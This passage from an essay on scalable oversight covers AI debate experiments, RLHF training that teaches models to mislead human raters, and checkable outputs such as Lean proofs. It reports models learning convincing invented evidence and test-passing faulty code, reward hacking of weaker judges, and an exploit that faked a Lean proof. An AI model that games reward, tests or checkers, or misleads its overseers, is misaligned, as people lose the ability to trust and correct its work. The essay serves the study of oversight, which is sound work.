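More recent experiments more closely resemble the roads officer's problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had opinions about Covid-19 judged factual claims about it. AI debates raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. They recruited 507 non-experts to judge debates on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that such aircraft had never existed. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

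After debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the single-adviser group, so an unlucky start may account for some of its gain. Another group read a debate and then answered a related question that the debate had not covered. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

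The judges' confidence was more informative. Among all judges who had read a debate about their question, 61% answered correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Combining several judges' verdicts also helped. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results further.

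AI judges benefited less from debate than human judges did. Many already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A developer who replaced human judges with a panel of identical models could therefore end up with a confident majority for the wrong answer.

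Debate raised human accuracy by 28 points in Khan's experiment, where the judges could not see the story they were asked about. The gains are smaller when people lack knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text, and they may depend on how far the debaters are ahead of the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

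### Training that rewards approval

Most people who use an AI system never see a debate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser condition, where judges do worse. Those experiments pessimistically made the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. A commercial model is usually built to give correct answers, but its training may also have made its mistakes more convincing.

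Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human ratings. People then judged the models' work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

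| Task and source of the reward | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

People approved of the models' work more often after the training, although it was rarely more correct. With the first kind of reward, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' work as before, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

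The training removed the signs that people had used to spot mistakes. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer would sometimes start by arguing for one option and end up arguing for the other, a fault that Kutrovátz would expect any attentive listener to catch. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programmers had relied on writing a few simple tests, which the trained model's faulty programs often passed in full. Its code was also harder to read, which left people more dependent on those tests.

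The models were small by today's standards, and the raters were in a hurry. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

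Using debate during training may reduce the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best score rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

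But in early runs the critic learned to win by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers stopped this by capping criticisms at 150 words or fewer, which also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers set such limits. The experiment involved no human judges, who may have different weaknesses.

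### Explanations and visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which an overseer might read in the hope of judging the answer better. Users often see these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages people to defer to the system. The steps look like human deliberation, so users may treat the system as an authority. Studies have found, however, that the steps do not always match the process that produced the answer. Lack's team also cites research suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random.

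The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. More trust would be reasonable if the explanations helped people see when a system was wrong, but earlier research suggests that they often don't. According to Bowman and colleagues, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others found that simple explanations made people trust AI systems too much and therefore do worse when working with them. Recchia's team cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better. The review did not find this effect in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

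An explanation is probably less dangerous when the reader also sees the best case against it. After reading arguments for both answers, Recchia's participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Those arguments were a kind of explanation, so Lack and colleagues' conclusion that developers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons seems too strong.

### What the judges relied on

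The design of these debates prevented judges from using most of the criteria that philosophers recommend. The two debaters were often copies of one model, so they had the same credentials and past record, and both had an equal interest in winning. Judges also could not count independent supporters. They had to rely on the arguments, Kutrovátz's first example of contextual knowledge.

Michael and colleagues examined the debates and single-adviser sessions in which their human judges chose wrongly. Judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, which is sensible but can go wrong. In a few debates the honest side had said something false and the judge noticed. The table lists the four most common problems in the debates, followed by reliance on rhetoric. Some debates had more than one problem:

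| What went wrong | Share of mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater did not use important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The judge gave in to rhetoric or style | 8% |

Rhetoric mattered less than Levy's warning about polished debaters suggests, although this finding rests on only about two dozen mistaken verdicts. Judges who heard only one adviser most often went wrong because they never got the decisive evidence from him, whereas in a debate the opponent can supply it.

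The successful judges therefore relied partly on what they could check themselves, not only on contextual knowledge. Khan's team told its judges to trust only quotations that the software had verified, and reading a quotation takes no expertise. In a good debate, the debaters break a question the judge cannot answer into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can answer. In Goldman's terms, they look for an exoteric statement that settles an esoteric dispute. This works well for questions about a story and for counting primes, but a dispute about metal fatigue may depend on a statement that only an engineer can assess.

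### Systems that outperform every expert

Sandwiching needs specialists who know more than the model, or at least questions with known answers. Once a system outperforms every specialist at a task, nobody can score its judges this way. Bowman and colleagues hope to develop methods so reliable that people can use them without scoring. Even if a method had worked on many scorable tasks, overseers would have to assume that it still worked on tasks nobody could score.

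That assumption may not hold. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the system being overseen grew stronger. Khan's finding that judges did better with more persuasive debaters is more encouraging, but it comes from debates about a story the judges couldn't read.

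Also, the dishonest debaters in these experiments argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to, and a system that misled people for other reasons might behave differently. Wen's team tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly recognised a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead people through approval training.

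## Answers that can be checked without knowing how they were found

Overseers can test some answers themselves, even when an AI system is better than every expert at finding them. The owner of a locked safe can try a combination that a stranger offers her without knowing how he got it or whether he is honest. Similarly, Hardwig could test his mechanic's repair by driving the car. How much the overseer still has to know depends on the kind of test.

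### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebra, was false. Monash Lens took the headline *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* from his post.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that points far apart never do either, so that someone could always reverse the map. Alpöge's counterexample, which he found with the AI model Claude Fable, turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

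- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the formulas send (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can do arithmetic with fractions can check that the three results match. For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2) the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes some university calculus or a computer algebra program.

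Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could have had more than a thousand other terms, all of which had to cancel. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

Mathematicians could accept the map without understanding where it came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement. Tao's derivation came a day later, and he still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explained which terms appear in the map but not the numbers in front of them.

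### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Another 2026 discovery settled a historical question about the elliptic curves that many websites and devices use to prove their identity. The US standards agency NIST published these curves in 2000, and each depends on a "seed", a string of 20 bytes. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to weaken the curves.

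The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock. The best available testimony about their origin was wrong, even though it came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who was said to have made them. According to the story, he had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the exact words.

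The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, checked Anthropic's claim by writing his own version of the program (Valsorda 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). The program starts the generator at a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time and tests whether each string produces a valid curve. When it starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves.

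A chance match is practically impossible, because trying 10,000 strings for every second of 1997 and 1998 would give only about 6 × 10¹¹ strings, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. A layperson who can run the program and compare two strings can therefore confirm where the seeds came from without trusting Claude, Anthropic or the NSA.

She would need more help to conclude that the curves are safe. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda calculated that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about a billion options. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness required about a trillion times as many options. She could check the multiplication herself, but she would need a cryptographer to tell her which proposal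 to compare the result with.

### How a proof checker works

Unlike the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, which needed only one example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can't rest on examples. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Specialists had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took another year to fix.

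With a proof assistant such as Lean, a program does this work. The author writes the theorem and its proof in an exact language, leaving out no step, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks them. Suppose Lean's library contains a proved theorem that the square of every even number is even. To apply it to 6, an author has to supply a proof that 6 is even. The kernel works out what her proof establishes and checks that this is what the theorem requires, so it would reject a proof that 8 is even.

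The kernel only checks proofs. Other parts of Lean help authors find them, but Lean's reference manual explains that the kernel checks whatever those parts produce, so a bug in one of them does not make the system unsound. The check is also the same whether the author was a professor, a student or an AI system.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them with occasional short instructions. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

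Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem when he received Anthropic's email. He did not know the sender and took him for a crank, he recalls in *FLT* (2026) on his blog Xena. That was a reasonable use of contextual knowledge, since strangers who write to mathematicians about the theorem are usually wrong. He later checked the proof in Lean, on a machine that Anthropic lent him, and it passed.

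### What a checked proof leaves to judge

Buzzard did not have to read the 13 million lines, but a user of a checked proof still has three things to establish.

| What to establish | Example of a failure | Knowledge mainly needed |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement means what it should | The code proves a lesser result than the paper announces | Substantial |
| Nobody slipped in an assumption | The proof relies on an extra axiom | Contextual |
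| The checker is sound | A bug lets a false proof through | Contextual for users, substantial for those who build checkers |

Buzzard explains the first problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that differs from the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

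Some statements take much more knowledge to check than others. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a program called comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that Lean's main library contains. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most difficult definitions. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

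Even a correct statement does not show that the accompanying paper is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with the Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. A reader can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked and still be misled by the paper's explanation of why it is true.

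Extra assumptions are easier to find. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and an ordinary proof uses at most three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows what a fraud might look like. The firm's researchers exploited a bug that made two parts of Lean interpret the same text differently, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction in a few lines. Lean's editor displayed the usual tick marks, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry. Someone who had never studied mathematics could have noticed it by comparing the list with the three standard axioms, but would have to trust that those three are harmless.

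The checker can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted it. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

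Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, drew a more favourable lesson in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The false proof needed a different bug in each program, and the makers of nanoda had already fixed theirs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Counting checkers therefore raises the same difficulty as counting experts, since two programs written independently are better evidence than several that share a design. A user doesn't need to understand the logic to find out whether the programs share a design.

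De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean has since added four checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote that proof under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and Lean's original kernel checked it, so users still have to place some trust in the original. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to. But users do not have to rely on that record, and Lean's guide to validating proofs advises them to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as if their author were trying to deceive them.

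### Testing a stronger party with a secret

An overseer can sometimes test a claim without a proof to read. The computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a famous example in the 1980s. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six dots and six lines, but no renaming turns one into the other. When graphs have thousands of dots, such a difference can be very hard to see.

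Suppose a powerful system, the prover, claims that two large graphs differ. A much weaker verifier can test the claim like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and sends the prover the scrambled copy.
3. The prover has to identify the graph she started with.
4. She compares the answer with her coin toss, then repeats the test with a new toss.

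If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover gets every answer right. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other and contains no information about the coin. The prover can then only guess, however clever it is. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is:

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

Even a verifier who began by giving the claim a 1% chance of being true should end up about 99.99% sure of it.

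She learns nothing about how the prover tells the graphs apart, because each answer only repeats the result of a coin toss that she already knew. She could have written out all 20 correct answers herself, but she is convinced because the prover got them right without seeing the coin. Running the test takes no skill with graphs, but she does have to keep the coin toss secret and scramble the dots properly. If she always left the first dot in place, the prover might recognise the graph from that dot alone.

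The roads officer could use the same kind of test. Suppose her AI system reports that the bridge's vibrations have changed since spring. She could choose 20 recordings, each at random from spring or autumn, remove the dates, and have the system sort them by season. If it got all 20 right, she would know that the spring and autumn recordings differed in some way. But steel also behaves differently in cold weather, so she would not know whether the bridge had become weaker. The mathematical test avoids this problem because the claim is only that the graphs differ.

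### Questions that have no such test

Some answers have a clear test, but the test is slow or expensive. Suppose an AI model designs new proteins to bind to a molecule involved in a disease. A laboratory can make the proteins and test whether they bind without knowing why the model chose those designs. But if only one design in nine binds, the laboratory has to make and test about nine proteins for each one that works. If it could test only 20, it would have roughly a 10% chance of finding none that bind. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, and finding out whether a protein is safe and helps patients could take years of trials.

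Most advice has no test of this kind. Suppose the system recommends that the council repair the old bridge now and replace it in 15 years. The officer can check the sums, and an engineer can check the assumed loads, but the council will never see how replacing the bridge at once would have turned out. A strategy may succeed by luck, and its worst effects may appear after the people who chose it have left. Research judgement is hard to test for a similar reason. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it was worth proving. Buzzard thought the Fermat proof told mathematicians essentially nothing new about mathematics, though a great deal about what AI systems could now do.

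The lack of a way to check answers affects how developers train AI systems as well as how people judge them. Wen's team found that models misled people far less when training rewarded correct answers instead of human approval. But developers can reward correctness only where they can check it. For advice and strategy, they often have to reward approval instead, so these answers are more likely to be persuasive without being right.

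Even a perfect test covers only the claim it was designed for. Lean could confirm that the theorem was true, but not that the code containing the proof was safe to run. Buzzard ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because a program written by an AI system could in theory delete his files.
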